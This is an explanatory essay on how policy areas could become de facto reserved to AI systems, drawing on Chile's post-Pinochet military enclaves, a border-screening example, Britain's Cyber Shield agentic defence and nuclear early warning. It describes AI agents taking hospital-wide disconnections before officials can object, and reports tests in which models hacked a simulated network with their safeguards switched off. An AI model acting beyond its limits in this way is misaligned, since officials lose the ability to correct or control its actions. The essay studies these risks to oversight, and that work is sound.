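# Policy areas most likely to become de facto reserved to AI systems

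## What a reserved domain is, and how one could form around AI

A reserved domain is a policy area that elected officials formally govern but an unelected actor controls in practice. Political scientists coined the term for countries that had recently left dictatorship, where elected governments took office but could not control certain policy areas. In most of these countries the unelected actor was the armed forces, and the reserved domains often included the army's budget and the prosecution of officers.

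A reserved domain could also form around AI systems, but in a different way. A government that hands a task to an automated system may keep the legal right to overrule it. When the government wants to use that right, it may find that the system has acted before anyone could object, that nobody can tell whether the system is wrong, or that turning it off would do more damage than leaving it on.

### The concept in political science

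The sociologist J. Samuel Valenzuela developed the idea of reserved domains while Chile was leaving military rule. In *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 1992, Valenzuela (1990) tried to define when a new democracy is consolidated. He did not think survival alone was enough, because elected governments can follow one another for years simply by never provoking the people who hold real power. He looked instead for institutions that weaken the effect of elections, and named four: tutelary powers, reserved domains, electoral rules designed to reduce one side's representation, and the standing possibility of a coup.

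A tutelary power is a broad, loosely defined oversight of everything a government does. Under military tutelage, elected civilians hold office, but officers supervise them and block decisions the military opposes. A reserved domain is narrower and removes only particular subjects from elected officials' control. For Valenzuela, a subject counts as a reserved domain only if elected officials want to control it and are stopped by a veiled or open threat of a return to authoritarian rule. The first condition excludes ordinary democratic arrangements, such as an independent central bank, that put a subject beyond politicians' daily control by agreement.

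Merkel (2004), in *Embedded and Defective Democracies*, places the same idea in a wider scheme. He divides a working democracy into five parts: free elections, political rights, civil rights, checks between the branches of government, and the "effective power to govern", which means that the people who won the election make the decisions. He calls a system a domain democracy when some "veto power" removes some subjects from their control. By Merkel's practical test, a domain is reserved rather than lawfully delegated if its holder can stop the legislature from taking it back.

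The term caught on, and *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, by Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, uses nearly the same phrase, "reserve domains", for limits that still bind elected governments after a dictatorship ends.

### Chile after 1990

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in the coup of 1973. In October 1988 he lost a plebiscite on another eight years in office, and in March 1990 an elected president, Patricio Aylwin, succeeded him. His government's 1980 constitution stayed in force, with amendments, as did several laws that protected the armed forces.

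| What the armed forces kept | What it meant for elected officials | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pinochet's post as army commander | Aylwin asked him to resign and could not make him | March 1998 |
| Job security for the commanders | The president needed the National Security Council's agreement to dismiss one | August 2005 |
| Four of the eight seats on that council | The council could demand information from any state official | Advisory only since August 2005 |
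| Nine appointed senators, four of them former heads of the services and the national police | Together with the elected right, they could block constitutional reform | March 2006 |
| A tenth of copper export revenue, for weapons | Congress did not approve the spending | Law of September 2019; the levy itself ends in 2032 |

Valenzuela records that officers also controlled promotions, military doctrine, teaching in their academies and military intelligence. The law forbade cutting their copper income below its 1989 level in real terms. In practice, the president could not remove the commanders. Montes and Vial (2005) point out in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* that a dismissal needed a majority of the council's eight members. Even with every civilian on his side, the president had to persuade at least one commander to vote against a colleague.

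Pinochet remained army chief until March 1998 and kept strong influence over politics while in that post, according to Inter Press Service. Congress undid most of the remaining powers in a reform in August 2005, according to MercoPress' *Chilean Congress ends with military tutelage* (2005). Cumplido Cereceda's *Reforma constitucional en Chile* treats that reform as the end of a process that began with the 1988 plebiscite.

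The copper money lasted longer. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, traces it to a law of 1958, fifteen years before the coup. The fund came to supply about a quarter of Chile's military budget, and the full text of the law stayed secret until December 2016. A reserved domain can apparently begin as an ordinary funding arrangement and become entrenched later. SIPRI's researchers conclude that such arrangements are "remarkably resilient". Montes and Vial are more hopeful, arguing that the military's enclaves slowed reform in Chile without stopping it. Both descriptions fit, since the domain was dismantled but this took between fifteen and twenty-nine years.

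### Reserved by law and reserved in practice

Everything in the table was reserved by law, so someone with access to the texts could have seen from them which powers the president lacked. The episode that best shows a domain reserved in practice came nine months into Aylwin's term. *The Long Road to Civilian Supremacy over the Military* (Weeks 2000) reconstructs it in detail.

In October 1990 the lower house of Chile's Congress set up a commission to find out why the army had paid Pinochet's son, a partner in a company the army had bought for several million dollars. On 19 December the defence minister, Patricio Rojas, told Pinochet's envoy that the general must resign immediately. That evening Pinochet called every soldier in the country to barracks. The army described this as an exercise in readiness and coordination. The government had no warning, did not know whether a coup was coming,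 and could do little except wait.

A government minister and Pinochet's envoy agreed the settlement outside the defence ministry, with Rojas excluded. A senator helped the commission with its final report, which was to find that Pinochet had known of nothing illegal. Congress lost no legal power that week, but Pinochet, the man the inquiry most concerned, would not have to testify.

The army made a second show of force on 28 May 1993, according to Human Rights Watch. Aylwin was abroad at the time, and Chatham House's *Chile* (1998) describes a real fear that the military might take control again. The army exerted this pressure without the National Security Council using its formal power to object to any act it thought endangered the institutional order. Montes and Vial note that the council had still never used that power by 2005.

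In December 1990, Pinochet had a practical veto, the power to make a lawful order ineffective or late, or to deter officials from giving it, without any legal right to refuse it. An official can face such a veto while keeping every legal power, because a legal power is only permission to give an order. No statute can guarantee that the order will arrive in time and change something, or that the official will be willing to bear the consequences of giving it.

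Practical vetoes are hard to document because officials who expect trouble stop giving the orders that would cause it. They are also easy to confuse with reluctance. Fuentes (2018), in *After Pinochet*, points to preferences, leadership style and strategic choices to explain why Chile's civilian leaders did not always use the tools they had. An unused power is therefore weak evidence of a veto. Better evidence is how the military responded when civilians pressed an issue, and in Chile that depended on the issue. When the government postponed the purchase of new aircraft in 1998, the air force commander was displeased, but he discussed it with the defence minister and accepted the decision. Weeks attributes the contrast to how much each matter meant to the officers, who saw an attack on Pinochet, unlike a delayed purchase, as an attack on the army itself.

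### Four tests for an AI system

If an AI system comes to block an elected official, it will be because of the nature of the task and how far the government has organized itself around the system, since the system has no soldiers to coerce anyone with. Speed, opacity, dependence and policy content are four tests that help identify such cases.

A policy area meets the speed test when decisions have to be made faster than an accountable official can make them. Officials tend to underestimate how long they need. Somebody has to notice the event, find the minister or her deputy, explain it, wait for an answer and pass the answer back down, and doing all of that in ten minutes would be quick. Governments can partly get round the problem through pre-authorisation, in which officials permit defined kinds of automatic action in advance, within stated limits. This keeps the official in charge of the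 cases she foresaw, but she has to decide at a drafting meeting months before the event, when nobody knows the particulars.

A system is opaque, in the sense used here, when officials cannot check its judgement against a source that does not rely on it. Whether anyone understands the software matters little. Few ministers could explain how radar works, but a minister who doubts a radar report can ask a pilot to go and look. Officials lose that kind of check when every second opinion draws on the same sensors, database or model. Even a good independent source may go unused because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Aylwin's government had a similar problem with people instead of machines. Officers controlled military intelligence, which must have made it harder for civilians to judge what the army meant to do that December.

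Of the four tests, dependence is the closest to what happened in Chile. A system meets it if switching the system off would stop the function or have consequences that officials won't accept. The usual protection is a fallback, a tested way of carrying out the function without the AI system. A manual procedure that nobody has run for five years hardly counts as tested. The threshold depends partly on how much political risk officials will take, because a government may tolerate a day of chaos in the week after a scandal but not before an election. Aylwin's ministers gave way for a comparable reason, since pressing on might have had consequences they weren't ready to accept.

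The policy-content test is whether the delegated task contains choices that elected officials would want to make themselves. A thermostat shows why the other tests are not enough. It is fast, it switches the boiler on and off without consulting anyone, and in a northern winter the occupants might find it hard to do without. Yet it takes no political choice away from anybody, because the occupants chose the temperature and the device only maintains it. The test plays the same role as Valenzuela's condition that officials must want to control the area. It comes logically before the other tests, though it is not usually the first worry, because a task without policy content leaves nothing to reserve, however fast or indispensable the machine is.

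### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers commonly classify automated systems by the human operator's role. With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until someone approves each action. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can interrupt it. With the person out of the loop, the system acts with nobody approving its actions or watching to interrupt them.

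These labels describe a design, and practice can drift away from it. An operator who has four seconds to approve each of several hundred recommendations is formally in the loop but has little time to exercise judgement. Legislators have found this difference hard to write into law. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, reported on a US bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin that would limit autonomous weapons. One critic objected that the bill called for "appropriate" levels of human judgement without defining the term, and thought this loophole would probably make the bill meaningless.

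The loop also concerns the operator, who is usually unelected. A trained officer may approve every action of a system that no minister can suspend. By contrast, a fully automatic system that nobody monitors poses little threat to democratic control if a minister can turn it off and run the service by hand the next day. The operator's place in the loop is useful evidence for the speed test but weaker evidence for the other three.

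### A minister and a border system

An invented case shows how the tests work. An interior minister is responsible for a border service that handles 100,000 arrivals a day. An automated system reads each traveller's passport, booking record and face, calculates a risk score, and either opens the gate or sends the traveller to an officer. The law allows the minister to suspend the system at any time with a signed order. After complaints that the system singles out people from one region, she decides to suspend it.

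The setting that determines whom the system flags is a policy choice. Suppose the police want 20 of the day's arrivals. At one setting, the system catches 18 of them and wrongly sends 1,000 other people for questioning. At a more sensitive setting, it catches 19 and wrongly sends 5,000. Whether one more arrest a day justifies questioning 4,000 more innocent people is a political question, but a contractor's engineer may have decided it while tuning the software.

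The system could act so fast that the minister's order comes too late. Suppose that on a Friday night it reacts to a batch of forged passports by refusing everyone who carries that country's documents. The duty officer needs ten minutes to reach the minister, who needs another twenty to understand the problem and sign the order. The mistake is easy to verify, her staff obey at once, and officers are ready to take over the desks, but by then the system has refused the passengers of eleven flights.

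Opacity alone could keep a minister from suspending the system, even when she has time to decide. Her officials warn her that it kept out forty dangerous people last month. She asks how they know, and their evidence is the risk scores. None of the forty entered the country, so nobody can observe what they would have done. The service used to pick travellers at random for a full manual check, which would have given her something to compare the scores with, but it stopped to save money. She cannot show that the system is wrong, and if she suspends it and an attack follows, everyone will know she signed the order, so she does not issue it.

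Dependence can keep an AI system in place even when its faults are clear. Suppose an independent audit has proved the bias and there is no time pressure. An officer working by hand clears about 200 travellers in a shift, so the country would need 500 officers on duty every day to replace the system. The service has kept 150, enough for 30,000 people. If the minister switched the system off, some 70,000 people would be waiting in airports and ferry terminals by the first night. The minister instead asks for a plan to recruit and train more staff, and leaves the system running in the meantime.

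The minister's order can also fail because of policy content, and this failure is harder to notice. This time the order arrives promptly, the audit is clear and 500 officers are at their desks, but they need instructions about whom to stop. The only instructions are a set of risk categories that the service copied, a year earlier, from the system's past results. The officers therefore send the same people from the same region to the same side room, even though the machine is off. The order has been carried out without achieving its purpose. If somebody tells the minister, she can fix this by writing her own criteria, which makes it the weakest of the four obstacles.

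### Who holds the veto

In each of these versions, the minister loses power without anyone refusing her anything, and someone else usually gains it. Whoever actually gains that power holds the veto, whether that is the AI system, the agency that runs it, or the company that supplies it.

When the scores are opaque, the border agency most likely holds the veto, because its officials choose which figures reach the minister's desk. When the country cannot do without the system, the supplier may hold it, especially if only the supplier can maintain the system and the contract is up for renewal. The Friday night case comes closest to a veto held by the system itself, because no person made the decision when it counted, although whoever drafted the emergency rule had some part in it. The distinction matters because the minister can replace the head of an agency and, with some difficulty, change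 suppliers, but neither step helps her when no human could have acted in time.

Valenzuela already counts senior civil servants and capitalists among the actors who can impose a reserved domain, and Merkel's list of veto powers includes entrepreneurs and multinational corporations. To cover human holders, such as an agency or a company that gains its hold through an AI system, the concept only has to accept the threat of disruption in place of the threat of dictatorship. This loosens the concept modestly. Treating the AI system itself as the holder would require a larger change, because both men had in mind actors who pursue interests, and it is disputable whether an AI system has any.

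### A forecast by analogy

Applying the concept to AI is a forecast by analogy. Valenzuela described governments that had already run into a veto. For AI, the evidence is mostly systems that governments have adopted, along with reasoning about what would happen if one of those governments tried to stop using them. There seems to be no established literature that applies the term "reserved domain" to AI.

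The ideas closest to a reserved domain for AI have other names. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) surveys several, including "AI-tocracy" and the "dictatorship of the algorithm", and warns that rules designed by private firms could become law in effect. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) defines the title term as automated systems that exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Both works are mainly concerned with the citizens subject to such systems, whereas a reserved domain concerns the officials who are supposed to control them. A system may treat citizens harshly and still be under official control, for example when a minister wants the harsh treatment.

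Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, come closer to describing how a reserved domain might form. They argue that AI is changing government incrementally, largely without the public's notice or consent. Dependence on AI would probably grow the same way, as governments eliminate staff positions one by one, with no single decision large enough to provoke a debate.

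AI might instead give elected leaders more control. A lecture from the Institute for Law & AI describes five mechanisms by which AI could expand presidential power, and bases them on technology that government already uses. Both forecasts can be true, even of the same system. If a minister ordered the border gates to stop more people, the change would take effect within seconds, and she might reasonably feel more powerful than any of her predecessors. She would encounter the practical veto only when she wanted the gates to stop deciding. A long record of a system doing what ministers ask is therefore weak evidence that they control it. One serious attempt to suspend it would be much better evidence of whether they do.

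## National cyber defence: Britain's Cyber Shield

National cyber defence means keeping intruders out of the computer systems a country depends on, such as those used by hospitals, water companies and government departments, and limiting the damage when they get in. Ministers answer for it in public, although most of the systems belong to companies and local public bodies. Britain's lead agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence service GCHQ. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC set out plans for Cyber Shield, a national defence that would rely on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

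Most of Cyber Shield does not exist yet, so nobody can try suspending it to see who objects. It is still a useful case because it is meant to act faster than people can, and Britain has not finished deciding what its agents may do without human approval.

### The plan

Security minister Dan Jarvis outlined the idea in April 2026, and GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, described it in a lecture in May. The NCSC is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026). The system would pair "red" agents, which probe a network for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which fix them and contain any intruder. The names come from security exercises in which a red team of human testers attacks a network and a blue team defends it.

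SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the six functions that the NCSC thinks the system needs:

- Reliable and explainable AI, which operators could trust to make significant changes to running systems.
- Federated agents, which belong to separate organisations but can cooperate securely.
- Vulnerability discovery and mitigation, on a scale beyond what human teams can manage.
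- Coordinated detection and response, in which a threat found at one organisation helps the others to contain it.
- National-level scanning of British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses.
- National-level mitigation, such as automatic blocking of web domains known to be malicious.

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that automated scanning already exists in some form but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC admits that some of the functions need significant progress in research. It intends the agents to find vulnerabilities and threats first and automate repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

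Current practice is much more cautious than the plan. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of testing advanced models in its own cyber defence, describes a team that ran published government code through a six-stage pipeline of AI agents, in which each stage challenged the one before. A team member then checked every line, confirmed again that the weakness was really exposed, and dealt with the false alarms.

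It is unclear when any of this would be ready. In May, Keast-Butler described a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In its July plan, the NCSC promised to "test, iterate, scale" but gave no dates. *Cyber Shield* (2026), a page in the NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026, still describes a programme to build such a defence.

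### Who would control the agents

The NCSC says the agents would work under the control of the organisations that own them, so a hospital or a water company would run its own. But Computer Weekly reports that government bodies or regulators, as well as owners, could set the agents' limits. It also reports that the agents would need to be able to run national operations on behalf of the UK.

These arrangements could conflict. If the NCSC wanted every agent in the country to block a domain that one hospital needed for its appointment system, it is unclear whose instruction would prevail. The answer would determine how far Cyber Shield centralises power over systems that now have thousands of separate managers.

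Ministers might well gain from federated agents. Today a minister who wants every water company to block a threat has to get the companies to do it, and some will be slow. With federated agents, one instruction could take effect across the country in seconds. But the same channel would let NCSC officials act nationally before the minister had heard of the problem.

### The case for speed

Britain's present caseload seems small enough for a diligent minister to follow each incident. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, or about four a week, and that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed around 75% of them to states.

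The NCSC expects AI to change this. It argues that attackers can now take minutes to do things that once took weeks, such as finding vulnerabilities (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). In July this was largely a forecast, since the NCSC had not yet seen a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack on real systems.

By November the NCSC was describing real incidents. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), it warned that attackers were using AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. The attacks took down some services and gave the attackers a foothold in some systems for further activity. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's judgement that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used common tools. But attackers could now work faster, more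 persistently and at lower cost.

The most striking evidence came on 1 December from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

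GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. There was also no security team watching (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Early detection is much of what Cyber Shield is supposed to provide, so the result does not show how the model would fare against a good defence.

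Five hours would be enough to find a minister, brief her and get a signature, but defenders do not know when the attack began. If they first notice the intruder five hours into the fastest run, they have eighteen minutes left. The low cost of attacks makes this worse, because a thousand attempts at the median price would come to $168,000, and no minister could be briefed on each of them in one night.

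On 3 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly called for organisations to contain intrusions by AI agents faster, as Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

### A Sunday night at a hospital

A hypothetical intrusion illustrates which decisions would have to be made at that speed. Suppose a hospital runs a blue (defensive) agent, and at 2.10 on a Sunday morning a maintenance contractor's account begins opening files it has never opened before. The agent ends the session and revokes the contractor's password. If this is a mistake, an engineer has to ring the help desk, which is too minor a problem for any elected official to want to hear about.

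By 2.12 the agent has found signs of the same intruder in sixty staff accounts, and it revokes those too. Twenty belong to doctors and nurses on shift, who can no longer open the electronic drug charts. They use paper forms instead, and each dose arrives perhaps twenty minutes late. The delay is harmless for most patients but could be serious for one with sepsis who is waiting for antibiotics. Revoking accounts is still a technical step, but it has begun to move risk from the hospital's computers to its patients.

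At 2.14 signs of the intrusion appear on the server that carries blood test results. The agent can disconnect the server, but the emergency department would then have to work without timely results, and ambulances would go to the next hospital, forty minutes away. If the agent leaves it connected, the intruder may encrypt the hospital's records and shut down most of its services for weeks.

Suppose that disconnecting the server takes the service down for six hours and certainly stops the attack, while a successful attack would take it down for three weeks, or 504 hours. An agent that counts every hour of downtime equally should disconnect the server whenever the chance of a successful attack is above 6 in 504, or 1 in 84. When the chance is only just above that threshold, about 83 of every 84 disconnections will be unnecessary.

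The calculation gives an hour lost without warning on a Sunday night the same weight as an hour lost in the third week, when the hospital has brought in extra staff and neighbouring hospitals have made room for its patients. If the sudden hours count ten times as much, the threshold rises to about 1 in 8. Computer science cannot determine the right weight, because setting it means choosing between the patients in ambulances that night and the larger number who would suffer in a long shutdown.

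At a water company, the equivalent step might be to cut the link between the control room and the pumping stations. Engineers would have to drive out and run the pumps by hand, and somebody would have to decide which districts they went to first.

The largest decision might be made without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospital's agent shares its warning, as it is meant to under the coordinated response function, and agents at forty other hospitals disconnect the same kind of server within a minute. Ambulances then have no nearby hospital to divert to. Each agent has taken a defensible step to protect its own hospital, but together they have closed emergency departments across a region, a decision that a health minister would certainly expect to make herself.

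### Defence as a political problem

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has made much the same point about agents in general. His September post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with a maxim he credits to the software security researcher Halvar Flake, that an attacker's problems are all technical and a defender's are all political.

Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attackers get a clear signal of whether a break-in worked, which automated tools handle well, while defenders often get no signal at all. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they feared. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that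 some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a botched defence that does the same.

Chismon mostly describes politics within a company, where the security team breaks something and another department complains. The argument extends fairly easily to government, since a minister who has to explain why forty emergency departments closed is in a similar position to the company's board, but must answer to more people.

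The NCSC offers organisations five criteria for judging what to automate: an action's reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether it can be reversed. Ending the contractor's session does well on all five, while disconnecting the results server does badly on several. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. He considers the safety of autonomous defensive action an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans a research agenda on it as part of Cyber Shield.

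If a human weighs every action, the defence runs at human speed, which is the problem Cyber Shield is meant to solve. Chismon accepts that limit for now, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. How long boards and ministers will accept it probably depends on how many successful attacks they have to explain.

### Limits set in advance

Pre-authorisation is one way to keep both speed and political responsibility. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, proposes "operational freedom within predefined political limits", with governments defining thresholds for intervention in advance. Within these limits, companies could take narrow and reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access, isolating resources or putting an AI agent into a safe mode. Governments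 would also pre-authorise limited categories of action for defensive agents. Public authorities would take charge if containment required anything beyond the limits, and entering computers in another country would need government authorisation.

He finds support for this in a White House memorandum of 12 August 2026. It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may carry out surveillance and disruption against foreign criminal groups, under the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*). The programme does not cover hackers working for states (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*). The government must approve every operation in writing. Clarke and colleagues note that key details are still to come.

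Written approval is practical in such a programme because the company and the government choose when to begin, and a criminal gang's server will probably still be there a few days later. The hospital cannot choose when it is attacked, so the memorandum offers little guidance about defence at home, where the thresholds would have to govern the response without written approval.

In one sense, ministers would still be in control, because government always works like this. A transport minister is still considered in control of the roads even though she does not decide each speeding fine. Revoking a contractor's password is similar, because it is a small, frequent action that a rule written months earlier covers well.

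The comparison is weaker for the results server. Disconnecting it counts as reversible because a technician can reconnect it in a minute, but that cannot undo the extra forty minutes a patient spent in an ambulance. If a minister's rule permits "reversible isolation" without specifying what must be reversible, she has authorised more than she probably meant to.

Narrow limits have a different weakness. In the case of the forty hospitals, every disconnection stayed within its own limits, but the rule didn't limit the total. A cap on simultaneous disconnections would fix that, but once it was reached, an agent at another hospital would have to leave a server connected even though an intruder might be inside. Someone would have to decide in advance which hospitals had priority, and few politicians would want to approve that list.

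An engineer at the supplier, who may never have heard of the minister, can also change the effect of her threshold without changing the rule. Suppose the minister lets agents disconnect a server when they calculate at least a 90% chance of intrusion. If the supplier then updates the model and the new version calculates higher probabilities from the same evidence, the agents could disconnect twice as many servers as before.

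Better drafting would help with much of this. A minister could set limits on consequences, such as hours without emergency care, and require fresh approval after each model update. She could also make every isolation lapse after thirty minutes unless a named official renewed it. The official would probably renew nearly every time, because few people with only half an hour to decide would reconnect a server that might contain an intruder. But the official would at least know there was a choice, and could send for help or overrule the agent's clearest mistakes.

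Pre-authorisation therefore seems likely to keep ministers in control of small, frequent actions. It is least reliable for rare, large ones, which are hard to foresee when drafting a rule and which ministers would most want to decide themselves.

### Old equipment and slow repairs

Several security specialists doubt that defence will get fast enough for any of this to arise. Michael Adjei of the security firm Illumio told SecurityWeek that most of the organisations a country depends on still have old infrastructure and patch slowly, so cyber defence "won't operate at true machine speed in practice". He also expects cost to be a problem for public bodies, according to Computer Weekly. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, another security firm, asked whether anyone would act on the findings of a large-scale scanner.

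An AI agent that finds a thousand software faults overnight does not much shorten the work of fixing them. Somebody still has to test that each patch, or correction to the software, does not break anything else, find a time when the system can stop, and install it. A hospital scanner or a water pump may run on software that its maker no longer supports, in which case there may be no patch to install.

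The NCSC made a related complaint in *Cyber chief* (2026), which blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The November announcement also predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests clients' security by attacking it, argued in July that organisations were typically falling to weak passwords and faulty configurations, not to the sophisticated AI-driven attacks that Cyber Shield is meant to counter. The November incidents did involve familiar weaknesses, but AI agents exploited them, which undermines the contrast he drew.

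Slow repair leaves people time to decide, but it may reduce ministers' control over containment. A hospital that cannot patch its results server this month has fewer ways to respond to an intruder, and disconnecting the server may be the only one that works. Old equipment could therefore push organisations towards the measure that harms patients most, and give them a reason to let an agent take it quickly.

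### Reliance on American models

The NCSC describes Cyber Shield as a sovereign capability but intends to build it with leading AI developers, and the two aims may be hard to combine. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, urges the European Union to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models. Britain would face the same problem if the best defensive agents ran on those models.

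In April 2026 the American company Anthropic declined to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain critical software, and in June it added 150 more in fifteen countries. By early July, a US export-control directive had required the company to suspend access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer.

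No foreign minister had a say in that decision. A British hospital using an agent built on one of those models would have lost that agent because of an order from Washington that had nothing to do with the hospital. The US military's reliance on one supplier's model raises a similar problem within one country.

Such an order might have little effect on attackers. The NCSC's November post describes them using cheap, capable open models, which anyone can download and run, or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Defenders could test an open model on the hospital's own network and keep it as a fallback, which would probably be worth the cost even if it performed worse.

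### The four tests and the holder of the veto

Cyber Shield would meet the speed test for one part of its work, containing intruders within minutes of detecting them. Most of its other work leaves ministers time to intervene, because scanning runs in the background, repairs take days or months, and replacing old equipment takes years.

The opacity test gives a mixed result. After an incident, human investigators can examine the records and the machines without relying on the agent that acted. This is a better check than the border minister had on her risk scores, but investigators are unlikely to finish while the ambulances are still waiting. They will also struggle to assess a disconnection after which nothing happened, since the agent may have stopped an attack or reacted to a false alarm. Red agents could regularly test the blue ones, but if both ran on the same model they might share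 its blind spots, so passing the test would be weak reassurance.

As of December 2026, Cyber Shield does not meet the dependence test, because there is hardly anything to switch off. Chismon advises continuing to improve security by traditional means rather than waiting for agents. Dependence could develop within a few years if organisations stopped hiring analysts for the night shift and the remaining staff lost the skills to do the work themselves. Switching off the agents would then be riskier than switching off the border gates, because an attacker who learned that a minister had suspended them could strike during the suspension.

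The functions differ widely in how much policy they involve. Scanning involves little that a minister would want to decide, beyond some questions of privacy. Disconnecting hospital systems and blocking domains nationally involve a great deal, and the argument for using AI because it is faster is also strongest for these functions.

If a veto forms, the AI system would hold it only briefly, when it acted before anyone could object. An American supplier, or the US government behind it, could exercise a cruder veto by withdrawing the model. The most likely long-term holder is the NCSC. It would probably write many of the shared limits and understand their practical effects better than any minister, and outsiders would find its advice hard to check because it is part of an intelligence service. Ministers would still control the agency in the ordinary ways, including by setting its budget and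 choosing its head. The NCSC has also been publicly warning against handing these decisions to machines, which is not how Pinochet's officers treated their own powers. The pressure to delegate comes mostly from attackers, whom ministers do not control.

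## Nuclear early warning

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack and telling national leaders about it before the missiles land. In the United States, satellites and radars detect launches, military staff judge whether a launch is part of an attack, and only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have both said that humans will keep control of these weapons. AI could still take over this policy area in practice, because the president's decision depends on the warning, and governments have promised much less about how they will produce it.

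### From sensor to president

Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, sets out the American procedure in detail. A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearer the coast takes about 15. If the president is to respond before it lands, several steps have to fit into that time:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight.
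2. Warning crews at bases in Colorado and Nebraska assess whether North America is under attack. They have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary answer.
3. Officers connect the president to senior advisers on a secure line. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options, in as little as 30 seconds.
4. The president decides, possibly in six minutes or less.
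5. The Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity with a code and sends the order to the launch crews, which takes a couple of minutes.
6. The crews of land-based missiles complete their checklist in a little more than a minute.

Steps 2 to 6 take about twelve and a half minutes. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, that would leave two and a half minutes to detect the launch, find the president and get the advisers on the line. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

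The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. AI did not create this shortage of time. In 1979 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, assumed the president would have three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

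Defenders of the present arrangement point out that no rule obliges a president to fire before the missiles land, and that some American nuclear forces would survive a first strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. Blair thinks the procedure pushes presidents towards launching anyway, and quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch".

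### Authority to launch and the warning picture

Congress wrote human control of nuclear weapons into the defence authorisation act for 2025. Section 1638 (reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws) makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions". The section leaves room for AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section.

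In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would go further, banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The ban was not yet law in mid-October, when the House had passed its version of the act but the Senate's was still a committee text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

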